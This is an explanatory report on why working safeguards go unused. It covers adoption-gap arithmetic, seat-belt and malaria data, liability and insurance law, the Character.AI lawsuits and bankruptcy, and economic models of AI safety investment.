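# Why known safeguards go unused: incentives, rules and governance

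## The steps between a working safeguard and a lower risk

A safeguard is a device, method or practice that lowers the chance or severity of a harm. Examples include seat belts, blade guards on saws and filters that stop an AI model from helping someone build a weapon. A safeguard reduces risk only if someone pays for it, installs it and uses it properly, and if the people it protects do not respond by behaving more dangerously. Working safeguards have often gone unused because one of these conditions was not met, and economists, lawyers and public health researchers have each studied why. The question now applies to advanced AI as well. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, found a lack of evidence on how to get protective measures adopted across the many companies and users involved.

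Coverage is the share of a risky activity that has the safeguard, such as the share of a factory's sawing done on saws with a guard. The adoption gap is the difference between how much a safeguard would reduce risk if people used it wherever it is worth its cost and how much it reduces risk in practice. *Lives Saved Calculations for Seat Belts and Frontal Air Bags* (Glassbrenner and Starnes, 2009), a report of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, estimates this gap for American seat belts. Belts saved about 15,147 lives in 2007 and would have saved another 5,024 if everyone had worn them, so about a quarter of the possible benefit was missing. For 2017, NHTSA estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives and could have saved another 2,549, so the missing share had fallen to about 15 percent.

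### From a working device to a safer activity

First, the safeguard has to work outside the laboratory, which is already difficult in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, concludes that sophisticated attackers can bypass current measures and that the measures' effectiveness varies by setting.

The people who decide must then know about the safeguard and trust it. Knowing about it does not guarantee that they will use it. In interviews with AI developers in Europe, *We are not Future-ready* (2025) found high general awareness of 19 techniques for protecting privacy, but adoption lagged behind. The developers widely accepted the simpler techniques. They considered some of the advanced ones promising but impractical, and hardly recognised others.

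The safeguard must also be worth its cost to the person deciding whether to use it, which doesn't follow from its being worth the cost to society as a whole. It is hard to persuade people to take preventive measures even when the benefits exceed the costs. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributes the slow spread of such measures partly to delay, since people must act now to avoid something unwanted later.

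An organisation that decides to adopt a safeguard still has to install it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions, and found a gap between the language model safeguards they advocated and those they had deployed. An installed safeguard still depends on people using it correctly. One participant in the study described employees who got round company policy by forwarding data to their private email accounts so that they could use ChatGPT.

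Finally, lowering the risk depends on people not offsetting the protection by taking more risk. In *Economics of Transportation Safety*, Savage (2021) gives the example that drivers may go faster after engineers straighten a road's curves.

Health researchers have measured chains like this one more thoroughly than anybody else. The idea goes back to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization. According to *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, few people cited it for thirty years because it came without metrics. *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating malaria, uses the term "effectiveness decay" for the loss of a treatment's effect at successive levels of a health system. In *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management* (2015), Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues multiplied the share of fevers for which families seek care by the share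 of patients who get a given drug, the share who complete the course and the drug's cure rate, then added up the results across drugs and providers. The recommended drug clears nearly every infection if patients take it promptly, but the chance that a malaria fever ended in a cure ranged from 8 to 72 percent across 43 African countries. The step that lost the most patients differed from country to country.

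People may receive a safeguard and not use it. In a campaign against lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic disease, in Burdwan district in West Bengal, health workers got the drug to 48.76 percent of people, but only 34.16 percent swallowed it, according to *Coverage and Awareness of and Compliance with Mass Drug Administration*. About three in ten of those who received the drug therefore never took it. Stopping transmission requires 85 percent of people to take it.

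### The arithmetic

The steps combine into a short formula:

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − effectiveness × coverage × correct use) × (1 + extra exposure)

Effectiveness is the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents when people use it as intended. Correct use is the share of the covered activity in which people use it that way. Extra exposure is the proportional increase in risk-taking that the safeguard causes. Knowledge, trust and cost are not separate terms because they act through coverage. For example, a buyer who has never heard of a device, or finds it too expensive, does not install it.

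Suppose a device has an effectiveness of 0.9, coverage of 0.5, correct use of 0.6 and extra exposure of 0.2. Multiplying the first three numbers gives 0.27, so 0.73 of the original risk remains. Multiplying that by 1.2 for the extra exposure gives 0.876. The device is 90 percent effective but cuts the total risk by about 12 percent. If it is worth its cost everywhere, the adoption gap is the difference between those two figures, or about 78 percentage points.

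Improving one number at a time, and leaving the rest alone, gives very different returns:

| Change | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Effectiveness rises from 0.9 to 1 | 16% |
| Extra exposure falls from 0.2 to 0 | 27% |
| Correct use rises from 0.6 to 1 | 34% |
| Coverage rises from 0.5 to 1 | 45% |

Perfecting this device would lower the risk by less than four percentage points, while fitting the imperfect version to the other half of the activity would lower it by more than thirty. This ranking depends on the starting numbers, and perfecting a safeguard that fails half the time would lower the risk much more. The extra exposure also matters, because at 37 percent instead of 20 it would cancel the whole benefit.

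### Who goes without

The most doubtful assumption in this arithmetic is that people who don't use a safeguard are no riskier than people who do. This is far from true of American car occupants. In 2023, observers found 91.9 percent of front-seat occupants wearing belts, according to NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Of the occupants killed that year whose belt use is known, 49 percent were unbelted. The National Safety Council gives similar figures for 2024, 91.2 and 48.4 percent.

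A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 percent in a car and by 60 percent in a light truck. If the unbelted 8 percent were otherwise like everyone else, they would account for 14 to 18 percent of deaths. The actual share is higher, partly because the survey of belt use covers only front seats in daylight. But even in daytime crashes, 42 percent of those who died were unbelted. That would mean the unbelted were roughly three to four and a half times as likely as the belted to be in a crash severe enough to kill an unprotected person. The figure is rough because the daytime deaths include back-seat passengers. The way unbelted people drive explains some of the difference. Partyka (1989), in *Belt Use in Serious Impacts Estimated from Fatality Data*, found that among drivers in fatal crashes, those whom police reported as speeding or drinking, or who had crashed before, were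 less often belted.

Glassbrenner and Starnes deal with the problem by using the belt use rate among "potential fatalities", the people in crashes that would kill them if they had no protection. Their calculation otherwise has the same form as the first bracket of the formula. A model fitted to state data relates this rate to the one observed on the road. When 91 percent of front-seat occupants wear belts in daylight, only about 79 percent of potential fatalities do. Even at 100 percent observed use, the model predicts that 9 percent of potential fatalities would be unbelted, so the official estimate of the lives belts could save is a little low.

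The correction can remove most of a safeguard's apparent benefit. Suppose that in the worked example the half of the activity without the device is twice as dangerous as the half with it. The device then covers only a third of the risk, and the cut in total risk drops from 12 percent to under 2. The last people to adopt the device are also the most valuable to reach, because they face the most danger. If the people in most danger buy protection first, however, counting users understates the safeguard's benefit.

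The formula's other simplifications matter less, but they can cause errors when it is used with real data. Researchers who estimate effectiveness from accident records usually measure a device as people actually use it. NHTSA's ratings for seat belts already reflect the motorists who put the shoulder strap behind their backs, so multiplying such a rating by the rate of correct use would count the misuse twice. The formula also assumes that misuse gives no protection, much as Galactionova and colleagues assume that a patient who stops the course early is not cured. A badly worn belt presumably gives some protection.

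The calculation also spreads the extra exposure over everybody. If only the people with the device take more risk, the cut in the worked example is 22 percent instead of 12. The calculation also handles only one safeguard at a time, and the benefits of two safeguards do not simply add up. Airbags reduce deaths by 14 percent among people not wearing a belt, but by 11 percent among people wearing one.

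### When going without is reasonable

Some safeguards should go unused. Savage argues that a low level of safety is not a market failure if the people choosing it know what prevention costs, understand how their actions affect the risk, and bear the full consequences, including harm to bystanders. Under those conditions, two people can reasonably choose different levels of safety because prevention costs one of them more or because one has less to lose. These conditions are hard to meet, and Savage thinks that transport markets meet none of them fully.

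Two comparisons separate justified from unjustified non-use. Society gains when the safeguard costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

cost < reduction in the chance of loss × size of the loss

The decision-maker gains only when it costs less than the share of that harm they expect to pay for:

cost < share borne × reduction in the chance of loss × size of the loss

Courts have used a comparison close to the social one to decide whether a defendant took reasonable care.

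Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million loss by one percentage point. It prevents $100,000 in expected harm, a net gain to society of $50,000. But if the decision-maker bears only 30 percent of the loss, the safeguard saves them $30,000 on average, and installing it leaves them $20,000 worse off. An owner who cares only about money will correctly decide not to install it. The decision-maker gains financially from installing it only if they bear more than 50 percent of the loss.

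At a price of $120,000, the safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevents, and leaving it out would be right for everyone, however well the device works. The same is true at the original price of $50,000 for a second owner whose operation is already much safer, because the device would lower the chance of loss by only 0.2 percentage points and prevent $20,000 of harm. The adoption gap is therefore defined to include only the places where a safeguard is worth its cost. A rule that forced both owners to install the device would gain society $50,000 at the first site and lose $30,000 at the second.

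The part of the loss that the first owner ignores is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Externalities can make up most of the total. According to an NHTSA announcement carried by KOZE, American road crashes in 2019 cost $340 billion, and people not directly involved in the crashes paid roughly three-quarters of that. The true externality is smaller, because that share includes insurance premiums, which the drivers who crash also pay. In AI, Bengio and colleagues point to the victims of fake intimate images, who suffer psychological and social harm that the tool's developer does not bear.

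An owner can also fail the private test by underestimating how much the safeguard lowers the risk. Someone who bears the entire loss, but believes that the safeguard lowers its chance by 0.3 percentage points when the true figure is one percentage point, will put the benefit at the same $30,000 and also refuse. An outside observer would see no difference between the two owners, but good information would change only the mistaken owner's mind.

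Both tests need an estimate of the harm prevented, which is usually the hardest number to get. Savage concedes that working out the ideal level of safety for a mode of transport may be practically impossible, and suggests looking instead for reasons people take too little care. The estimate is harder still for the most advanced AI, because developers cannot yet give solid numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A company that declines an AI safeguard may therefore be leaving strangers exposed to harm, or it may have judged correctly that the measure does little. Determining which is true requires evidence about that particular safeguard.

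Governments and companies commonly use mandates and voluntary commitments to close an adoption gap without waiting for private incentives to change. A mandate is a legal requirement to adopt a safeguard or reach a safety level. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces.

A working safeguard often goes unused because the party who could pay for prevention does not expect to pay for the harm. Buyers may not ask for protection, and people who have it may not use it. Some safeguards, such as automatic couplers between railway cars or the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, provide much of their benefit only once others adopt them too. A firm that slows down to be careful can lose out to its competitors, and people who feel protected may take more risk. A mandate can address several of these problems if legislators target it well and somebody enforces it. Developers of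 advanced AI face most of these problems at once, and their safeguards also cost money and reduce performance. So far, these developers are bound mostly by their own promises.

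## Who pays for prevention and who bears the harm: liability and insurance

Around 1900, American employers paid for little of the harm their workplaces caused. They were liable in principle, meaning they had a legal duty to pay for harm they caused, and injured workers and bereaved families could sue. But courts usually rejected the claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the worker was partly at fault. Aldrich (2001), in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States*, cites surveys from about 1900 in which only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything. The average payment was about half a year's pay. If that average excludes the families who got nothing, a death cost the employer about three months' wages in compensation on average. A machine guard that would prevent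 one death had to cost less than that to pay for itself, unless it also saved the employer some disruption.

Coal mining was especially dangerous. Aldrich gives these death rates per thousand miners per year:

| Mines | Early 1890s (1890–1894) | Early 1900s (1900–1904) |
|---|---|---|
| British coal | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| American soft coal (bituminous) | 2.52 | 3.53 |
| American hard coal (anthracite) | 3.29 | 3.13 |

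In the early 1890s an American soft-coal miner was about 1.6 times as likely as a British miner to die at work in a given year. Ten years later the ratio was about 2.8, because the British rate had fallen by a fifth and the American one had risen by 40 percent.

The low cost of accidents to employers explains only part of this gap. British coal lay deep and sold at a high price, so mine owners there dug out nearly all of it and held up the roof with waste rock. Their miners worked close together, where a supervisor could watch them, and did little blasting. American coal was plentiful and near the surface. Miners there worked in separate rooms between pillars of coal, blasted a great deal and were mostly paid by the ton, which gave them their own reason to skip precautions. Railways had a similar gap. In 1901 American train crews died at more than three times the British rate, but they also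 handled much more freight, which was more dangerous than carrying passengers.

### Making accidents expensive

Changes within the United States are better evidence, because the geology stayed the same while the law changed. In 1908 Congress passed a liability law that sharply limited employers' defences against claims by railway workers in interstate commerce. The cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000. A safeguard that cost $1,000 for every death it prevented would have left a railway $800 worse off per life saved before the law, and $1,000 better off after it.

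The states went further with workers' compensation, an idea from Europe. Under these laws, employers owed a fixed payment for every injury, so injured workers no longer had to sue and prove negligence. New York passed the first such law in 1910, and 44 states passed one between 1911 and 1921. Businesses liked the predictable costs and fewer labour disputes, while unions and reformers expected larger and more certain payments. The union leader Samuel Gompers, who had studied the German system, was impressed by how it had got businesses interested in safety.

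Large companies became interested in preventing injuries. They guarded machines, required hard hats and safety glasses, and set up safety departments led by engineers. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 11.7 in 1937–1939, a drop of nearly three-quarters, and deaths fell by about two-thirds.

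Aldrich credits the higher cost of accidents with starting this decline but names several other causes. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer were new and prone to injury. Electric power improved factory lighting and reduced the dangers of the old machinery for transmitting power. Some coal mining moved from underground to open pits. The size of the decline also depends on the years compared, since injuries rose in booms and the late 1930s were not a boom. Manufacturing injuries fell from 24.2 to 14.9 per million hours between 1926 and 1939, then rose to 18.6 by 1945 as the war economy filled factories with new workers.

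The same compensation laws covered small firms and the steel companies, but the small firms reduced their risks much less. Aldrich attributes this to insurance premiums, which were essentially the same for a small firm whatever its accident record. The laws made accidents more expensive for small firms as a group, but they did not make prevention more profitable for any one firm, because its insurer kept the savings. Size itself may account for some of the difference, since a small firm could hardly employ a safety engineer. Underground coal mining, which had many small firms and high safety costs, also improved only modestly. Its one clear success was a decline in explosions, which came from technology that the federal Bureau of Mines had developed.

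### When an entire trade is careless

Workers' compensation made employers pay whether or not they had been careless. For many other kinds of harm, the injured person has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit refused to define reasonable care as whatever firms in the trade usually do. Under that definition, firms would owe nothing for leaving out a safeguard that nobody in their trade had installed.

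In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges north from Norfolk, Virginia. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had gone into the Breakwater, and those of their masters who testified had received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast, because the tugs' owner had not supplied radios and the masters' own sets did not work.

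In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tugs liable for lacking working radios, although only one towing company on the coast equipped its tugs with them. An adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it could warn a master of dangers that he could learn about in no other way. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care but can't define it, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He could have decided the case without this principle, because he found that the trade had no settled custom about radios and that, where some operators thought a device necessary, a court could conclude that the others were "too slack". Later courts have cited the principle in cases about blood banks, tobacco and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. When a company adopts a safeguard early, its competitors therefore face a greater risk of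 liability if they go without it.

Hand gave the reasoning a formula fifteen years later. In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York Harbor cast off a line between two rows of barges, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, asked whether the barge's owner shared the blame. The answer depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). An owner who omits the precaution is liable if

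B < P × L

This is close to the social cost test in the previous section, but that test uses how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. That is more exact, because few precautions remove a risk entirely.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded harbour at the height of the war. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether custom should decide if an attendant had to stay aboard at night. Custom therefore remains evidence of reasonable care, and a company that follows its industry's practice has a partial defence.

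If courts applied the Hand formula perfectly, a firm that skipped a worthwhile precaution would pay for all the resulting harm, so its interest would match society's. But courts would need to know the burden of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss, and someone would have to sue.

### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when firms know more than a regulator about the risks of their activity and the cost of reducing them. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because the legal system spends money only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must supervise everyone. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or when they would probably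 escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that many activities need both.

Liability was well suited to a death in a railway yard in 1910, because the company knew the yard, could afford to pay damages and was easy to identify as the train's owner. The case for liability is mixed for advanced AI. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. But the damages from an AI disaster could exceed a developer's assets, and victims may struggle to trace harm to one company when several AI systems interact.

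Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard prevents $10 million of expected harm, so society gains $9 million after the cost. But the firm has only $20 million to lose, so the safeguard saves it an average of one percent of that, or $200,000. Buying it would leave the firm $800,000 worse off on average. The firm would need at least $100 million at stake to break even. Larger damages would not change its decision, because it would lose the same $20 million whether the court awarded $1 billion or $10 billion.

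Precautions come at a slight discount to the firm, because victims could otherwise have taken the money spent on safety in a bankruptcy. This discount matters very little for rare catastrophes. If the disaster in this example starts out with a 2 percent chance, the discount reduces the firm's expected loss on the safeguard from $800,000 to $790,000. It would make the safeguard worth buying only if the disaster were more than 81 percent likely to begin with.

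Firms do respond to this incentive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage. One of them, Judson Boomhower's study of bankruptcy and insurance in drilling, found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

### Character.AI and the state of AI liability

Character.AI, a Californian company whose app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities, seems to be a recent example of a judgment-proof firm. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that the company failed to notify her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to its chatbots. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle her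 case and four others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The five families had not received any money and their settlements were not final, according to court documents seen by Reuters and reported in F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*. In early December the company selected two buyers. Smirks and Pangs, a new company, offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and business, and Disney offered $20 million for a technology licence, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge still has to approve both sales.

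The theory predicts that such a firm's victims will not be fully compensated, and that the firm will take too little care because it expects this. The families may well receive less than Character.AI owes them, but the size of the settlements is secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the company's assets. The January agreement also included other defendants, Google and Character.AI's two founders, as ABC17 News reported, and the bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google.

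The prediction about care has less support. The company was failing mainly for ordinary commercial reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing court documents, reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month by August. The company listed possible litigation costs as one contributing cause. It may also have responded to the lawsuits by taking more care. In the autumn of 2025, after the deaths that the families were suing over, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A lawyer for the families said he had seen no company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. A company that felt immune to lawsuits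 would have had less reason to give up those users, although regulators and bad publicity were pushing in the same direction.

Character.AI is a better example of how a firm can become judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, after the harm occurs but before it has to pay. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа* reported that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licence to Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Two years later, Character.AI put its total assets at no more than $100 million. A buyer in an American bankruptcy can usually take over a business without its old debts, so law enforcers also worry about what happens after the sale. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reported that a lawyer for 40 state attorneys general told the court the states did not want the same harms to "start over with a new purchaser". Smirks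 and Pangs will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18.

Even a solvent company may avoid a judgment by keeping a dispute out of court. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother who was suing Character.AI said that the company had insisted on private arbitration, threatened years of appeals if the family did not agree, and then refused to take part once they filed for it. This is one side's account, but it describes the kind of escape from liability that Shavell considered a reason for regulation.

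The settlements also left legal questions open. In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before a jury or an appeals court could consider either point, but other cases may get that far. Families have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over similar harms, and eight state attorneys general sued it in October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported that month. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI says that it has industry-leading protections for young users.

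Legislators have made some of these claims easier to bring, although the changes do not help injured people collect from a bankrupt developer. In 2025 California gave people harmed by certain failures of companion chatbots a right to sue the operator. It also barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. The European Union dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but it had already revised its general product liability rules. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by defective software do not have to prove negligence. A court may presume the defect when a case is very complex technically. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put these rules into national law.

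### What insurers can add

Compulsory insurance is a common answer to that problem. Suppose the law required the firm with $20 million to insure against the full $1 billion disaster, which had a 2 percent chance of happening each year. A premium that just covered the expected loss would be $20 million a year. If the insurer could verify the $1 million safeguard, which halves the chance, the premium would fall to $10 million, and the firm would buy the safeguard. Even the lower premium is half of everything the firm owns, so it might still have to close, which would be the right outcome if the business is not worth the danger it creates. But if the insurer charges every firm the same premium, as insurers did with small employers in the 1910s, the firm gains nothing from the safeguard.

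Insurance worked well for factory boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance and inspection together. Its engineers examined boilers before the company covered them and returned regularly afterwards, and owners who ignored a serious defect could lose their cover. These inspections were a private counterpart to those that federal law already required for steamboat boilers. Owners who bought such a policy may already have been more careful than average, so a good safety record among insured boilers could overstate what the inspections achieved.

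Insurance could also make a business more dangerous. In *Our Seamen* (1873), the British politician Samuel Plimsoll accused some shipowners of sending overloaded and rotten ships to sea insured for more than they were worth. Suppose a ship is worth £8,000 and is insured for £10,000. If it sinks, the owner gains £2,000 and the crew may drown. Money spent on repairs reduces the owner's chance of that gain. Plimsoll blamed the practice of dividing each policy among underwriters, which left each with too small a share to make contesting a suspicious claim worthwhile. Because the evidence usually sank with the ship, it is hard to establish how many losses were of this kind.

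Moral hazard is the loss of care that comes from having insurance. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can charge safer customers less, make customers bear part of each loss, monitor behaviour, set safety conditions and refuse claims from customers who break them. They can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers, for instance, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Insurers cannot do much about deliberate attacks, since attackers can't buy cover for them.

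Trout applies this reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, although other organisations funded the study. Ordinary business policies probably cover most of the small losses AI now causes, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, but insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. Policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what they pay for any single claim. Trout finds that these gaps leave the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

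He had expected judgment-proof developers to be the main reason to require insurance, but changed his mind. He asked whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt a developer, because he estimated that commercial insurers would cover no more than that for one company. It would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, but it plausibly would bankrupt smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. His figures date from 2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. Anthropic is now worth more than twenty times that, which strengthens his doubt that the largest developers are judgment-proof.

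The $20 billion in this test is based on what insurers can pay, but an AI disaster could cost far more. Suppose a developer with $200 billion contributed to a pandemic that did $2 trillion of damage. It would bear at most a tenth of the harm, so it would gain financially only from safeguards that cost less than a tenth of the expected harm they prevented. Adding $20 billion of insurance would raise the share that the developer and its insurer could pay from 10 to 11 percent. Trout's finding is therefore consistent with large developers being judgment-proof against the worst disasters, and it means that ordinary insurance would do little to change that.

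Trout sees more promise in how insurers might correct other problems, such as founders' overconfidence, the damage one company's disaster would do to the whole industry's reputation, and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it. He proposes a narrow law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. A single insurer would have reason to fund research, since no rival insurer could benefit from it for free. But the insurer would still have to judge which safeguards lower the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it couldn't, its premiums would not reward developers for adopting those safeguards.

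### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

Many people use an AI model through a product that another company has built on it, so several firms can pay for safety and each may leave it to the others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this situation mathematically, with one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that save money by using a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. In the basic version of the analysis, the agencies bear all the losses from such accidents and the provider bears none.

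The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much further safety training to pay for, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how expensive the remaining errors are. The firm's own investment in safety data is k, and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data does. The exponent β sets how quickly errors fall as data accumulates.

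The provider may underinvest in safety because it invests before negotiating its fees. Better safety makes the model more valuable to every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that value through its fees. For example, if the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription and has a ρ of 0.5, the formulas imply that it invests only a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the firms are also investing. The firms would collectively gain by paying the provider to invest more, but separate fee negotiations do not produce that extra investment.

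Competition pushes the firms that use the model the other way. A safer chatbot lowers a travel agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency gains those customers but its rivals lose them, so the firms aim for more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, β equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, their target is about 53 percent above that level. It is still about 3 percent below the level that would be best if consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products were also counted. Neither benchmark directly includes the harm that accidents do to customers. More competition can also reduce total safety spending, because firms with smaller profits gain less from each improvement.

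Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum safety standard raises investment only if it is stricter than what firms already do. Fines for accidents also raise investment, but both measures reduce profits, and strict rules could lead firms to stop using the provider's model or the provider to leave the market. Subsidies avoid that problem, but taxpayers pay for them. These results assume perfect enforcement and depend on how Tsoy sets up the problem. Earlier work by Laufer and colleagues, which modelled a single firm without competition, found that a weak safety rule could reduce investment. In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents and finds similar behaviour.

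Tsoy's model covers errors that happen often enough for more training data to reduce them predictably, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency whose chatbot misleads customers every week can see what those mistakes cost, but a provider whose AI might help someone start an epidemic gets no such regular feedback, and most of the people harmed would not be its customers.

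## Buyers who do not ask and users who do not comply: car seat belts and airbags

A seat belt mainly protects the person who wears it, so a car buyer has a direct interest in having one. In the United States that interest was too weak to bring belts into general use. By 1955 doctors and engineers had good evidence that belts prevented deaths, but most Americans did not wear them until the 1990s. Buyers found it hard to judge a rare danger, carmakers expected to earn nothing from selling protection, and owners did not fasten the belts they had. A different remedy worked for each of these problems.

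### Belts as a paid option

In 1949 the carmaker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars. A year later, it found that owners had used only 1,000 of them. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for NHTSA, describes the misconceptions behind this reluctance. Many people believed that a driver who was thrown clear of a crash was safer than one who stayed inside, although researchers at Cornell University found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Others feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Only 0.2 percent of accidents that caused injuries were followed by fire, and 0.3 percent involved submersion.

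Even buyers who wanted seat belts could not easily tell good ones from bad. In 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands, and two-thirds failed its tests because buckles broke, stitching tore or anchors gave way. The failures included belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

Ford made safety a selling point of its 1956 models and set aside a third of its advertising budget to promote it. The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, lists belts as a $9 option, while Ronan gives about $30 for a front pair with installation. Ford announced that one in seven buyers had ordered belts, while another count puts the share at 11.2 percent. Both figures are far above the 2 percent that writers sometimes quote. Across the industry, probably 5 to 7 percent of buyers took belts. Ford might have sold more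 if it had not run short. Robert McNamara, then a Ford vice-president, told a House subcommittee that the company had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month.

Ford dropped the campaign within months, and the industry took this as proof that safety does not sell, a conclusion Ronan disputes. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while General Motors (GM), which had opposed belts, stayed at 50.8 percent. These shares can't isolate the effect of the campaign, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own, but they make it unlikely that talking about safety ruined Ford's sales. GM worried that anything that reminded customers of crashes would make driving seem less fun and hurt every carmaker.

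Ronan calculates that the ten-year delay after 1956 led to 200,000 avoidable deaths, based on Ford's estimate that belts could halve a death toll of 40,000 a year. The calculation assumes that everybody would have worn the belts, which later experience makes very doubtful.

### Compulsory fitting and the ignition interlock

In 1963 only 9 percent of American cars had belts, according to Waters, Macnabb and Brown, in *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*. By 1966 the figure was about 30 percent. That year Congress passed a law allowing the federal government to set safety standards for new cars, and the first standards, which included belts, took effect in 1968. Carmakers had warned that the rules would reduce sales and that people would not wear belts. They were wrong about sales, but belt use was low. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology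 Policy*, report that by 1970 belts were available in 77 to 80 percent of vehicles, but only 25 to 30 percent of motorists wore them.

The law still did some good. In 1966, 44 percent of people who had chosen to buy belts said they always wore them. Only 30 percent of vehicles had belts, so about 13 percent of all motorists always wore them, and the share wearing belts may have doubled over the next four years. Among people who had belts, however, the rate fell to between 31 and 39 percent. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a drop when a rule gives belts to people who had not asked for them.

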